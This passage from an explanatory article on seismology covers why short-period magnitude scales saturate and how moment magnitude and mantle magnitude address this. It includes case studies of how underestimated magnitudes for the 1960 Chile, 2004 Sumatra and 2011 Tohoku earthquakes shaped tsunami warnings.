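| Delays that matter (k) | Spectrum falls as | Amplitude grows as | Rise in Ms per unit of moment magnitude | Range in Geller's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
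| 0 | flat | M₀ | 1.5 | Ms below 6.76 |
| 1 | 1/f | M₀^(2/3) | 1 | 6.76 to 8.12 |
| 2 | 1/f² | M₀^(1/3) | 0.5 | 8.12 to 8.22 |
| 3 | 1/f³ | no growth | 0 | Ms stays at 8.22 |

By Geller's formulas, the changes come at fault lengths of about 18, 88 and 110 km. The Chilean fault was seven times as long as the last of these. For 1-second waves, the same changes come in much smaller earthquakes, and mb stops rising at 6.0, when Ms is only about 6.3. Geller thought this ceiling was probably 0.3 or 0.4 too low.

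Hanks and Kanamori explain that once an earthquake is large enough, the amplitude of its short waves reflects the conditions under which small parts of the fault break, rather than the size of the whole rupture. A saturated magnitude can still help engineers estimate how hard the ground will shake at short periods, but it is a poor guide to how much of the sea floor has moved.

### Do the scales stop or only slow down?

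Seismologists have disagreed about whether the spectrum falls as 1/f² or 1/f³, which determines whether a magnitude has a true ceiling. Aki tested both and preferred 1/f², partly because it reproduced the relation between mb and Ms that Beno Gutenberg and Richter had published in 1956. Geller checked Gutenberg and Richter's unpublished worksheets and found that they had mostly measured body waves at periods of about 4 to 12 seconds. Aki had assumed a period of 1 second, so the agreement was weak evidence for 1/f². Modern 1-second data fitted Geller's 1/f³ model better.

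Geller also described a case in which Ms would have no maximum. In some models of a spreading crack, slip stops everywhere on the fault at once, and the abrupt stop sends out waves whose spectrum falls only as 1/f². Body-wave magnitude would still have a maximum, because seismologists read it from the beginning of the record, before the waves from the stop arrive.

American government seismologists took mb from the largest pulse in the first five cycles of the P wave, which for 1-second waves means roughly the first five seconds of an earthquake that may last for minutes. Boore (1986), in *Short-Period P- and S-Wave Radiation from Large Earthquakes*, used measurements by Heidi Houston and Kanamori of the largest short-period swing anywhere in the P wave, for 19 earthquakes that included Chile. Magnitudes calculated from these measurements showed no sign of levelling off, even at a moment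 magnitude of 9.5. Part of the ceiling on mb therefore came from reading only the start of the P wave, and the same paper records could have given a higher value.

Boore found that the 1/f² model fitted these amplitudes and that the 1/f³ model failed completely. But the 1/f² model did not match the surface-wave magnitudes of large earthquakes, so neither spectrum seems to describe a great earthquake at all periods. The catalogues provide good evidence that magnitudes measured at a period of 20 seconds level off, but not that those measured at 1 second have a strict ceiling.

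Even without a ceiling, short waves are a poor measure of the size of the largest earthquakes. The spectrum adds up a whole wave train, while a magnitude depends on the train's highest swing, and a longer earthquake spreads its energy over a longer train. In Boore's method, the typical height of the waves is the spectral amplitude divided by the square root of the duration. Since duration grows as M₀^(1/3), the typical height grows only as M₀^(1/6), and a magnitude based on it rises at a quarter of the true rate.

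Recent data on smaller earthquakes show a gentler slowdown than the simple theory predicts. Trugman and Ben-Zion (2024), in *Potency–Magnitude Scaling Relations and a Unified Earthquake Catalog*, compared local magnitude with physical size across the western United States. In theory, log₁₀ M₀ should rise by 3 for each unit of ML in large earthquakes, which means ML should increase at half the true rate. The steepest rise consistent with their data is about 2.0 to 2.4, so ML still increases at roughly 60 to 75% of the true rate. However, most of their earthquakes were between ML 3.5 and 6, and the uncertainty grows quickly above that range. Simulated seismograms produced a similar curve, which suggests that the lack of large earthquakes in the data doesn't fully explain the difference.

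### Seismic moment and moment magnitude

Seismic moment is the stiffness of the rock around the fault (μ) times the area that slips (S) times the average slip (D):

M₀ = μ × S × D.

Very long waves add up over the whole fault, so their amplitude gives M₀ directly. Kanamori turned this into a magnitude by way of energy. He estimated the energy of a great earthquake as W₀ = M₀/(2 × 10⁴), and put it into an existing formula that linked energy to magnitude, log₁₀ W₀ = 1.5M + 11.8. Seismologists normally used that formula to get energy from magnitude, so a saturated magnitude gave too little energy. Kanamori ran it the other way. Since the logarithm of 2 × 10⁴ is 4.3, the result is log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5Mw + 16.1, with M₀ in dyne-centimetres. There are 10⁷ dyne-centimetres in a newton-metre (N m), so in modern units

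Mw = (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1) / 1.5.

Some authors use 9.05 instead of 9.1, following Hanks and Kanamori, who wrote the same relation with a rounded constant. Trugman and Ben-Zion note that the two versions differ by 0.033 magnitude units, which occasionally changes the first decimal place.

Geller lists the Chilean fault as 800 km long and 200 km wide, with an average slip of 21 m. His value for the moment implies a stiffness of about 7 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre. These figures give:

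- Area: 800,000 m × 200,000 m = 1.6 × 10¹¹ m²
- Moment: 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.6 × 10¹¹ × 21 = 2.35 × 10²³ N m
- Magnitude: (23.37 − 9.1) / 1.5 = 9.51

Kanamori and Cipar estimated an average slip of 24 m, which would raise the answer to 9.55. But they found the moment first, by matching calculated waves to a record from Pasadena, California, and then derived the slip from the moment and the estimated area of the fault. An error in their choice of stiffness would therefore make the slip wrong without affecting the magnitude.

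An increase of one unit in Mw multiplies the seismic moment by 10^1.5, or about 32, and an increase of two units multiplies it by 1,000. Anyone who took the original 8.3 as the full size of the Chile earthquake would have underestimated its moment by a factor of about 63.

Weinstein and Okal (2005), in *The Mantle Magnitude Mm and the Slowness Parameter Θ*, explain that the number 1.5 in the formula makes Mw follow Ms over the range where Ms is already partly saturated (the second row of the table above). Most large earthquakes therefore kept roughly the magnitudes they already had, and Mw differed from Ms mainly for the very largest. The table below shows six earthquakes from Geller's list, with Mw calculated from his moments.

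| Earthquake | Ms | Fault (km) | Slip (m) | Moment (10²¹ N m) | Mw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanto, Japan, 1923 | 8.2 | 130 × 70 | 2.1 | 0.76 | 7.9 |
| Tokachi-Oki, Japan, 1952 | 8.3 | 180 × 100 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Sanriku, Japan, 1933 | 8.3 | 185 × 100 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| Rat Islands, Alaska, 1965 | 7.9 | 500 × 150 | 2.5 | 14 | 8.7 |
| Alaska, 1964 | 8.5 | 500 × 300 | 7 | 52 | 9.1 |
| Chile, 1960 | 8.3 | 800 × 200 | 21 | 240 | 9.5 |

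Three of these earthquakes have an Ms of 8.3, though the largest has 140 times the moment of the smallest. Others are ranked in the wrong order. The Rat Islands earthquake was rated lower than Kanto despite having 18 times its moment, and Alaska was rated above the larger Chile earthquake. Near the ceiling, Ms mostly reflects how strongly each earthquake happened to radiate 20-second waves.

For the same reason, nobody can calculate the moment of a great earthquake from its Ms. In Geller's model, the moment doubles as Ms rises from 8.12 to 8.22, and an Ms of 8.22 is consistent with any larger moment. Geller recommended estimating moment from the area of the fault when no direct measurement exists. He also advised engineers to state the largest earthquake a project might face as a moment, and gave the Alaskan oil pipeline as a probable example.

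Saturated magnitudes had also distorted the historical record of the world's earthquakes. When Kanamori recalculated the energy released each year, the average for 1950 to 1965 was more than ten times as high as in the decades before or the decade after. The curve based on Ms had looked entirely different. A few giant earthquakes, above all Chile's, released most of the energy, but their Ms values were only slightly higher than those of ordinary great earthquakes.

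Good evidence of the Chilean earthquake's size existed from the start. Two groups in California recorded the whole Earth oscillating after the earthquake, one with an instrument that measured strain in the ground and the other with a gravity meter. Geller calls these the first conclusive observations of such oscillations. He later used 150 hours of the strain record to estimate that the Chilean earthquake had 3.3 times the moment of the 1964 Alaskan earthquake. But in 1960 seismologists had no established way to turn such long waves into a magnitude.

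### The price of longer waves

A magnitude that does not saturate takes longer to produce. The fault has to finish breaking, which in Chile took nearly four minutes. The waves then have to reach a seismograph. Surface waves travel at about 4 km per second, so they take more than four minutes to cover 1,000 km and over 40 minutes to cover 10,000 km. Finally, the record has to be long enough to contain the wave, and one cycle of the longest waves in routine use lasts four and a half minutes.

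Magnitudes measured from shorter waves are available sooner but stop rising at a lower value. Lay and Kanamori (2011), in *Insights from the great 2011 Japan earthquake*, report that Japan's forecasters issued a tsunami warning 2 minutes and 40 seconds after that earthquake began, based on a first magnitude of 7.9 for an earthquake that turned out to be 9.0. The first magnitude for the 2004 Sumatra earthquake was 8.0, although its actual magnitude was also above 9.

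According to Weinstein and Okal, an earthquake with a moment of about 10²¹ N m poses little danger across an ocean, while those above 10²² N m can kill people on distant shores. These moments correspond to moment magnitudes of 7.9 and 8.6, but Ms may be about the same for both, so tsunami forecasters cannot rely on it to tell such earthquakes apart.

Emile Okal and Jacques Talandier introduced the mantle magnitude, Mm, in 1989 to get a quick answer without this ceiling. It uses Rayleigh waves, a rolling kind of surface wave, at periods between about 50 and 300 seconds. Waves this long reach down into the mantle, the layer below the crust. A computer takes the record from a single station, calculates the amplitude X of the ground motion at each of several periods, and applies

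Mm = log₁₀ X + C_D + C_S − 0.90.

C_D corrects for distance. C_S corrects for how strongly an earthquake excites waves of each period. It uses an average depth and direction of slip because the real ones take time to work out. The result estimates the moment directly, as Mm = log₁₀ M₀ − 13 with M₀ in newton-metres. A moment of 10²¹ N m gives 8, 10²² gives 9, and the Chile earthquake would give 10.4. The original procedure keeps the largest value from each record because cancellation lowers the amplitude, so the period with the highest result is probably the one least affected.

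By 2005, the tsunami centre in Tahiti had used Mm routinely for more than a decade. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii began using it in 1999. Weinstein and Okal checked the Hawaiian results for 192 earthquakes, some 120,000 measurements at periods from 51 to 273 seconds, against moments that Harvard University published later. Converted to Mw, the measurements were right on average to within about 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The original procedure kept only the largest value from each record, which made the estimates about 0.25 too high on average, though that may be the safer error for a warning centre.

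The magnitude estimates for two large earthquakes, in Peru in 2001 and off Hokkaido in 2003, were too low. Weinstein and Okal attribute this to having too many stations in North America, in directions where these earthquakes sent out weak waves. For small earthquakes, estimates at a period of 273 seconds could be 0.6 of a unit too high, because small earthquakes produce so little motion at the longest periods that some instruments recorded mostly background noise. A method that extends the scale to larger earthquakes can therefore be less accurate for small ones.

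Measuring long waves from a distance works for warning the far side of an ocean, which a tsunami takes hours to reach, but is less useful for the nearest coast. The Hawaiian centre also used a method called Mwp to estimate the moment from P waves, which travel about twice as fast as surface waves. Adding up the ground displacement over the length of the P wave captures the slow part of the motion, which is missed when only a single 1-second swing is measured.

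Mm can also saturate. It relies on waves with periods of up to a few minutes rather than 20 seconds, so it should begin to underestimate ruptures that last much longer than 273 seconds. Slow ruptures can also be underestimated. In "tsunami earthquakes", which raise much larger waves than their seismic records suggest, the rupture may spread at only about 1 km per second, and cancellation then weakens even the mantle waves. To detect these earthquakes, the Hawaiian centre compares the energy E in the short-period body waves with the moment M₀ from the long-period waves, using Θ = log₁₀(E/M₀). The expected value is about −4.9. In known tsunami earthquakes it is 1 to 1.4 lower, so they radiated between a tenth and a twenty-fifth of the energy normal for their moment.

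## Sumatra, 2004: a first magnitude of 8.0 for an earthquake above 9

At 00:59 UTC on 26 December 2004, just before 8 a.m. local time, a fault began to slip off the northwestern coast of Sumatra. The rupture spread north for at least 1,200 km over eight to ten minutes, and the tsunami it caused killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. Fifteen minutes after the rupture began, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii estimated the earthquake's magnitude at 8.0. The centre already used the mantle magnitude Mm, but this first estimate came from Mwp, which can be calculated before the surface waves arrive.

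### How the estimate rose

The table combines the timeline from NOAA (2004), the US ocean and weather agency that runs the centre, with the times the US Geological Survey gives for its own estimates (USGS, 2024).

| Time after the start | Who made the estimate | Magnitude | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | Tsunami centre, first bulletin | 8.0 | Mwp |
| 17 min | USGS, automatic, not public | 6.2 | mb |
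| 27 min | USGS, automatic, not public | 8.2 | Mw, quick automatic solution |
| 1 h 5 min | Tsunami centre, second bulletin | 8.5 | later waves |
| 1 h 23 min | USGS, public | 8.5 | Ms |
| 4 h 26 min | Harvard University | 8.9 | Mw, long-period waves |
| Next day | Harvard University | 9.0 | Mw, long-period waves |

Seismologists had good records of the earthquake, but the way they calculated its magnitude from them made the first estimates too low. Shearer and Bürgmann (2010), in *Lessons Learned from the 2004 Sumatra-Andaman Megathrust Rupture*, point out that few nearby stations stayed on scale, but more than 400 stations around the world recorded the earthquake, and modern digital instruments can capture the waves of an earthquake above magnitude 9. USGS recalls that the first readings went off the charts and that the instruments saturated. That may be true of paper drums and of stations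 near the fault, but it doesn't explain the low magnitudes.

In March 2005 Seth Stein and Emile Okal raised the figure to 9.3. Kanamori's 2006 review, *Seismological Aspects of the December 2004 Great Sumatra-Andaman Earthquake*, gives a moment of 6.5 × 10²² N m and a magnitude of 9.18, within a range of 9.1 to 9.3. The difference between 8.0 and 9.2 corresponds to a factor of 10^(1.5 × 1.2), or about 63, in moment. The factor is 45 if the magnitude was 9.1 and 89 if it was 9.3. Chile's 8.3 also underestimated the moment by a factor of about 63.

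Press accounts made the gap look much smaller. Democracy Now!'s *Scientists Originally Underestimated Size of Earthquake* (2004) called a 9.0 ten times more powerful than an 8.0, and the Los Angeles Times' *A Tremor, Then a Sigh of Relief, Before the Cataclysm Rushed In* called it ten times larger. An increase of one unit in magnitude multiplies wave amplitude by ten but moment by 32. Scientific American's *Reanalysis Reveals Tsunami-Spawning Quake to Be Second Largest Known* correctly reported that Stein and Okal's estimate made the earthquake 2.5 times as strong as Harvard's 9.0 did, but it placed their estimate on the Richter scale, where values level off near 7.

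### Why Mwp gave 8.0

Kanjo, Furudate and Tsuboi (2006), in *Application of Mwp to the Great December 26, 2004 Sumatra Earthquake*, set out the method. Far from an earthquake, the ground displacement in the P wave is roughly proportional to the rate at which the fault is releasing moment. Adding up the displacement as the wave comes in therefore gives the moment released so far. Mwp takes the first peak of this running total, P₁, and converts it with

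M₀ = P₁ × 4πρα³r / F,

where ρ is the density of the rock along the path, α the speed of the P wave, r the distance and F a factor for direction, since an earthquake sends stronger P waves some ways than others. (If a later swing, from waves reflected off the surface above the earthquake, makes a larger difference, the method uses that difference instead of P₁.) Nobody knows F in the first minutes, so the method ignores it, calculates Mw as usual and adds 0.2 to compensate.

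At a station in Matsushiro, Japan, this gave 8.0, which a standard correction for large earthquakes raised to 8.2. (The correction formula as Kanjo and colleagues print it would give 8.4, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.) They used 120 seconds of P wave, but the high-frequency waves in the same record lasted about 500 seconds. Using another group's rupture model, they estimated that the earthquake released a moment of 1.6 × 10²² N m in its first 120 seconds, which corresponds to magnitude 8.7. Even a perfect measurement of that period would have missed about three quarters of the earthquake's total moment.

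The rest of the error had other causes, including the constant P-wave speed, α, used to calculate Mwp. The method was designed for stations within a few hundred kilometres and set α at 7.9 km per second, but P waves that travel further go deeper, where they move faster. The calculated moment is proportional to the cube of α, so doubling α multiplies the moment by eight and adds 0.6 to the magnitude. When Kanjo and colleagues let α increase with distance, the Matsushiro record gave a magnitude of 8.5, and the average of 15 stations was 8.6.

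An earthquake of magnitude 8.6 struck the next stretch of the fault on 28 March 2005. Its high-frequency waves lasted only about 100 seconds, so they fitted inside the two-minute window. The original method, with its correction, gave 8.4, and the revised one gave 8.7. Both versions did worse by 0.7 to 0.8 of a unit on the December earthquake, so the length of the rupture probably accounts for most of the error. The closing of the window cannot explain a difference this large by itself. Perhaps the first peak came well before the two minutes were up.

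Closing the measurement window too early makes a magnitude level off, and so does using too short a wave period. The Mwp window closed before waves from the northern part of the fault had reached the station, so a longer record would have included them. The Ms of 8.5 came more than an hour later, when the whole wave train had arrived at many stations. A longer record would not have corrected this value, because the 20-second waves used to measure it had cancelled one another.

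Lengthening the window for P waves works only until other waves start to arrive on top of them. Weinstein and Okal stopped at 150 seconds for this reason in their study of the Sumatra earthquake's energy. The Matsushiro observatory used a rougher method that averaged the squared speed of the ground over four minutes, whatever waves arrived in that time. This gave a magnitude of 8.8 from only three stations, and the observatory e-mailed the result to the headquarters of the Japan Meteorological Agency. Kanjo and colleagues don't give the time of the e-mail.

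### Why 300-second waves were still too short

Harvard's 9.0 came from waves with a period of 300 seconds, fifteen times as long as those behind Ms but shorter than the rupture. If a rupture advances steadily, cancellation multiplies the amplitude of a wave by roughly

sin(x)/x, where x = π × duration / period.

For a duration of 500 seconds, the result is 0.17 at a period of 300 seconds. Harvard's moment of 3.95 × 10²² N m was about 40% of Stein and Okal's, so the real loss was smaller, presumably in part because Harvard had adapted its calculation to an earthquake of this size.

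Menke, Abend and colleagues (2006), in *Review of the Source Characteristics of the Great Sumatra-Andaman Islands Earthquake*, show that the measured magnitude rises with the period of the waves, from 8.2 at 150 seconds to 9.3 at the longest periods. Weinstein and Okal found the same pattern in January 2005, when they applied Mm to the earthquake. Their 2,197 measurements averaged 0.63 below Harvard's 9.0. The routine version of Mm stopped at 273 seconds, so they extended it to 410. At that period the average was only 0.15 below Harvard's value, and keeping the largest value from each station gave about 8.9.

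Stein and Okal used the oscillations of the whole Earth, the slowest of which takes about 54 minutes (3,230 seconds) to complete one cycle. The rupture lasted less than a sixth of that time, so there was almost no cancellation, and the formula above gives a factor of 0.96. Their moment was 1.0 × 10²³ N m. This method is too slow for a warning, since even one cycle takes longer than the tsunami took to reach Banda Aceh.

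### The case against 9.3

Stein and Okal first suggested that part of the northern fault had slipped too slowly to show up in 300-second waves. Geophysicists at Berkeley used the permanent shift of 41 GPS stations to estimate a magnitude of 9.15, and thought that 25 to 35% of the slip came more than an hour after the start, according to Innovations Report's *Geophysicists upgrade Dec. 26 Sumatran quake responsible for deadly tsunami*. Later evidence went against slow slip. GPS stations in northern Thailand had reached their final positions within ten minutes, and a tide gauge in the Andaman Islands that seemed to show a delayed movement had a faulty clock. Roland Bürgmann, one of the Berkeley group, concluded with Shearer in 2010 that there was no convincing evidence for slow slip.

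However, Victor Tsai and colleagues reached a magnitude of 9.3 without assuming slow slip. They treated the earthquake as five successive shocks along the fault, all fast enough to produce ordinary seismic waves.

The Berkeley group's other objection was about the dip, the angle at which the fault slopes down into the Earth. A gently sloping fault sends out weaker long waves for the same moment, so assuming a gentler slope gives a larger moment from the same records. For shallow faults of this kind, long waves determine the product M₀ × sin(2δ), where δ is the dip, much better than they determine M₀ itself. Shearer and Bürgmann list the dips and moments in published models. Four of these models used only seismic waves: those of Stein and Okal, Tsai and colleagues, Charles Ammon and colleagues, and Martin Vallée. The last column below uses the middle of each range of dips.

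| Model | Dip | M₀ (10²² N m) | Mw | M₀ × sin(2δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and Okal | 8° | 10 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
| Tsai and colleagues | 5.8–8.1° | 11.7 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
| Ammon and colleagues | 12–17.5° | 6.5 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Vallée | 16° | 5.6 | 9.1 | 3.0 |

The moments differ by a factor of two, but the products differ by less than a fifth, so the four models imply fairly similar waves despite their different dips. With a dip of 12 to 15 degrees, Stein and Okal's oscillations would give a magnitude between 9.1 and 9.2.

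The Berkeley group put the dip at about 8 degrees near the top of the fault and 10 to 18 degrees further down. Shearer and Bürgmann think the depths of the aftershocks are too uncertain to settle the matter. A value of 9.1 or 9.2 seems more likely than 9.3, though the higher figure remains possible. (Kanamori's 9.18 and the 9.1 for Ammon's model come from the same moment, with different rounding of the constant in the formula for Mw.)

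Harvard's 9.0 also assumed a dip of about 8 degrees. With a dip of 15 degrees, the same 300-second waves would have given 8.8, so the estimate came close to the modern range partly because two errors offset each other.

### What the low figure changed

In their first bulletin, the staff in Hawaii correctly told countries around the Pacific that they faced no destructive tsunami. Charles McCreery, the centre's director, told reporters that "based on it being an 8.0" they had assumed a local tsunami in the Indian Ocean, with damage confined to Sumatra. That was reasonable, since earthquakes of that size seldom endanger distant coasts. Menke and colleagues note that earthquakes of that size happen roughly once a year, and those of about magnitude 9 only a few times a century.

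The epicentre also misled them. Fryer (2005), in *Indian Ocean tsunami offers valuable lessons*, explains that it marked only the southern end of the break. From there, Sumatra seemed to shield the Malay Peninsula, and waves heading southwest would take seven hours to reach Madagascar. The middle of the fault was about 480 km further north, and from there the tsunami travelled due west towards Sri Lanka and due east towards Thailand. A magnitude estimate above 9 would have corrected part of this mistake, because an earthquake of that size needs a fault many hundreds of kilometres long.

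The second bulletin gave a magnitude of 8.5 and mentioned a possible tsunami near the epicentre. Fryer writes that even at that magnitude the tsunami might have been small. The March 2005 earthquake supports his point. The Star-Bulletin (2005) reported that it produced no destructive tsunami, only a small wave on a gauge at Cocos Island, and that a geophysicist at the centre was baffled. A magnitude in the middle eights was not enough to show whether there was a destructive tsunami without a measurement of the sea.

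The warning centre in Hawaii had only one source of sea-level measurements in the Indian Ocean, the same Cocos gauge. Its first reading, a wave of half a metre, arrived four hours and 26 minutes after the earthquake, in the same minute as Harvard's magnitude estimate of 8.9. By then the staff had learned of deaths in Sri Lanka from a Reuters story. In *The day that changed tsunami science* (Jacobson, 2014), Weinstein recalls concluding from the news and the new magnitude together that a destructive tsunami was crossing the entire ocean.

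The centre also lacked contacts in the countries in the tsunami's path. Smith (2006), in *Extreme Waves*, describes how it tried to reach them without any system set up in advance. Eddie Bernard, who then directed NOAA's tsunami research laboratory, told Jacobson that the speed of the warning wasn't the issue, because "there was nobody on the other end of the line." According to NOAA's timeline, people had been calling for warning programmes outside the Pacific since 1985, with little result.

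Fryer thinks the same first magnitude in the Pacific would not have led to harm on distant shores, because the centre would have corrected it and warned them in time. This suggests the low figure was dangerous mainly because the Indian Ocean had no system to catch the error.

### What a correct magnitude could have achieved

A correct magnitude was barely possible within 15 minutes, because the fault was slipping for more than half that time and the waves then had to reach the stations. At an Antarctic station whose record Shearer and Bürgmann reproduce, the P wave began to arrive after 11 minutes and was still arriving after 20. Nearer stations could have recorded all of it sooner. The duration of the high-frequency waves was a clue to the earthquake's size, since a rupture that spreads at 2.5 km per second for 500 seconds breaks 1,250 km of fault. Kanamori adds that a very long wave, the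 W phase, showed the earthquake's extreme size before the S waves arrived. Menke and colleagues judge that several methods proposed after the earthquake could have given a good magnitude within 30 minutes.

The arrival times below are NOAA's, and some were provisional. The deaths come from Shearer and Bürgmann.

| Coast | First waves | Time left after 15 minutes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sumatra | 16 min | about 1 min | 165,659 (all Indonesia) |
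| Thailand | 1 h 46 min | 1 h 31 min | 11,029 |
| Sri Lanka | 1 h 46 min | 1 h 31 min | 35,322 |
| India | 1 h 46 min | 1 h 31 min | 18,045 |
| Maldives | 3 h 31 min | 3 h 16 min | over 100 |
| Somalia | about 7 h 15 min | about 7 h | almost 300 |

On the nearest coasts, even an accurate magnitude from Hawaii could not have helped much. Survivors in Banda Aceh told the Los Angeles Times that the water came about half an hour after the shaking, which would have left perhaps 15 minutes to get a message from Hawaii to people in the street. The shaking was the only practical warning. Indonesia had over 70% of the deaths, so even a perfect bulletin would not have prevented most of them. The Nicobar Islands, whose dead are counted in India's total, also had only minutes.

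Thailand had the best chance of using a correct figure. Officials in Bangkok saw the bulletin about a possible tsunami near the epicentre, but hesitated to risk a false alarm at the height of the tourist season. One of them said afterwards that there hadn't been much information. An hour and 21 minutes after the earthquake, the meteorology department published a notice that people might feel the tremor. Officials would have found it much harder to dismiss a magnitude above 9 with an explicit warning for Thailand.

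In Sri Lanka, the deputy head of the meteorology department considered asking radio and television stations to broadcast an alert. He felt he had no authority to do so without credible evidence of a threat, which a clear warning from Hawaii might have provided. He was still discussing it when someone called from Trincomalee to say the town was under two feet of water.

India is a more doubtful case, because officers there had better evidence than a magnitude, and a more accurate magnitude would probably have been passed no further than their reports were. After the wave struck Car Nicobar, the air base there managed to send a mayday, which reached an air base outside Madras (now Chennai) when the tsunami was probably still an hour or more from the mainland. The air force confirmed the message and sent transport planes within 20 minutes, but apparently told no civilian officials that a wave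 might be coming. In a government office in Madras, a man watching a seismograph thought there might be a tsunami and telephoned New Delhi, as procedure required.

The centre's own calls show roughly how long an improvised warning took. It learned of the 8.9 four hours and 26 minutes after the earthquake. It then telephoned Australia and the American military, but it reached the American embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius only when the State Department set up a conference call almost three hours later. By then the waves had passed Mauritius and were reaching the northernmost part of Africa's east coast. If the centre had learned the correct magnitude after 30 minutes and the calls had taken just as long, it would have reached the embassies about three hours and 20 minutes after the earthquake. That would have been too late for Thailand, Sri Lanka and India, and only minutes before the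 first waves in the Maldives, but almost four hours before they reached Somalia. In Kenya, where officials closed the beaches after a warning, one person died.

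## Japan, 2011: a magnitude of 7.9 and the tsunami warnings built on it

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a fault under the sea off north-eastern Japan began to slip. It ruptured for about three minutes, causing an earthquake with a moment magnitude of 9.0, the largest that instruments have recorded in Japan. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Report on The 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (2012) listed 16,278 dead and 2,994 missing. More than 90% of the dead drowned in the tsunami, according to *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities* (Ando, Ishida and colleagues, 2013).

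The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning at 14:49, using a magnitude of 7.9. The true seismic moment was about 45 times what that figure implies. Unlike most of the countries that received the low magnitude from Hawaii in 2004, Japan had a means of passing on warnings. Its system converted the magnitude into a predicted tsunami height for each stretch of coast, which people could compare with the height of their sea wall.

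### From the first shaking to a forecast height

Tsunamis from nearby faults can reach Japan's coast within minutes, so the agency aims to issue its first warning about three minutes after an earthquake. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) describes the procedure:

1. About 280 seismometers send their records to the agency in real time. A computer uses them to work out the earthquake's location and its JMA magnitude, Mj.
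2. The computer searches a database of tsunamis that the agency has simulated in advance for the closest match in location and magnitude. Ozaki (2011), in *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*, puts the number of simulations at more than 100,000.
3. The matching simulation gives an arrival time and a height for each of 66 coastal regions.
4. The agency issues warnings with these heights. It then refines the magnitude, watches the sea level and revises the warnings.

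In 2011 forecasts gave tsunami heights in eight steps, from 0.5 m to "10 m or more". The top step was also a ceiling, but the words "or more" made clear that the waves could be higher than 10 m.

Using the database is faster than running a new simulation, but it means the first warning relies on the magnitude alone for the earthquake's size. If the magnitude is too low, the computer selects a tsunami simulated for a smaller fault, and no later step in those three minutes can correct the choice.

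### Why Mj gave 7.9

Mj depends on the largest swing that strong-motion seismometers record in waves with periods up to five or six seconds. In *Rapid magnitude estimation of great earthquakes for tsunami warning*, Katsumata, Aoki and colleagues attribute the low value to this cutoff. A six-second wave completes thirty cycles in three minutes, so most of the motion cancels, as it did with the 20-second waves from Chile.

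The Japan Meteorological Agency compares the 2011 earthquake with a 2003 earthquake off Tokachi, whose moment magnitude and Mj were both 8.0. The 2011 earthquake had about 32 times the moment of the 2003 one, but its first Mj was lower.

The separate system that warns people of shaking used a similar magnitude, which levelled off. Hoshiba, Iwakiri and colleagues (2011) trace the system's estimates in *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*, a companion to Ozaki's paper with the same main title. The estimate was 4.3 at 5.4 seconds after the first station detected the earthquake, 7.2 at 8.6 seconds and 8.1 at 117 seconds, in the final update. They describe 8.1 as almost the upper limit of this kind of magnitude. That estimate was available just before the tsunami warning went out, but it would have helped little because it still implied a moment 22 times too small.

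The agency raised Mj to 8.4 at 16:00, and its catalogue keeps that value. The original error of 1.1 units therefore had two parts. About 0.5 came from calculating Mj within three minutes, presumably because larger waves and more records came in later. The other 0.6 remained when the records were complete, so it came from the scale itself. The two parts correspond to factors of about 5.6 and 8 in seismic moment.

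A good magnitude estimate was physically possible from the records in time for the first warning, because the rupture was much shorter than in Sumatra and the stations were close. After the disaster, the agency tested a method that calculates Mw from the ground displacement in accelerometer records, and it reached 8.8 within 140 seconds. Katsumata and colleagues developed another method, based on long-period waves, that reached its final value within three minutes. But both methods were tested on an earthquake whose size was already known, and neither was in use on the day.

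### How the forecasts rose

The agency corrected its forecasts using measurements of sea level. A buoy about 10 km off the city of Kamaishi used GPS to measure the height of the water, and at about 15:10 it recorded a rapid rise.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:46 | The earthquake begins |
| 14:49 | First tsunami warning, from Mj 7.9 |
| about 15:01 | The agency should have Mw, but cannot calculate it |
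| about 15:10 | The sea rises quickly at the Kamaishi buoy |
| 15:14 | First upgrade of the warning |
| 15:20 to 15:35 | Waves of 10 to 20 m strike most of the places where Ando and colleagues later interviewed people |
| 15:30 | Second upgrade |
| 16:00 | The agency raises Mj to 8.4 |
| 17:48 | The agency publishes Mw 8.8 |
| 13 March | The agency raises Mw to 9.0 |

The next table compares the forecast heights with the highest values from tide gauges. The agency released the forecasts about a minute after the warnings.

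| Region | 14:50 | 15:14 | 15:31 | Tide gauges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwate | 3 m | 6 m | over 10 m | Miyako 8.5 m or higher, Ofunato 8.0 m or higher |
| Miyagi | 6 m | over 10 m | over 10 m | Ayukawa 8.6 m or higher |
| Fukushima | 3 m | 6 m | over 10 m | Soma 9.3 m or higher |

The water left marks as high as 16 m around the gauge at Ofunato, more than five times the height first forecast for Iwate. Ando and colleagues report that the water reached about 40 m in places, but that figure includes run-up, the height to which a wave climbs a slope, so it can't be compared with a forecast for the shoreline.

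The low magnitude can explain most of the error in the forecast heights without any fault in the simulations. If large earthquakes are scaled-up copies of small ones, 45 times the moment means about 3.6 times the slip (the cube root of 45). A tsunami's height should grow roughly in proportion to the slip, so a forecast of 3 m would become 11 m and one of 6 m would become 21 m.

Ozaki notes that the buoys showed a steep rise only five to ten minutes before the large waves reached the coast. The upgrade at 15:14 therefore left little time, and many people never heard it because of power cuts, so much of the coast had to rely on the first warning.

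### A magnitude that agreed with expectations

Research had predicted an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in the region. The Japan Meteorological Agency writes that its staff considered the magnitude of 7.9 and the location appropriate because both were close to that prediction. Katsumata and colleagues call this "a lack of awareness of underestimation".

The prediction came from a government research body that had used about 400 years of earthquake history to divide the sea floor off north-eastern Japan into segments, and had assumed that each would break more or less independently. According to Ando and colleagues, it gave a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi within 30 years, a figure the media had made well known. *Japan Faces Up to Failure of Its Earthquake Preparations* (Cyranoski, 2011) reports an expected magnitude of about 7.7 for the zone where the 2011 earthquake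 began. But in 2011 several segments broke together. The only known earthquake in the region that may have been as large happened in 869, long before the period the forecasters used.

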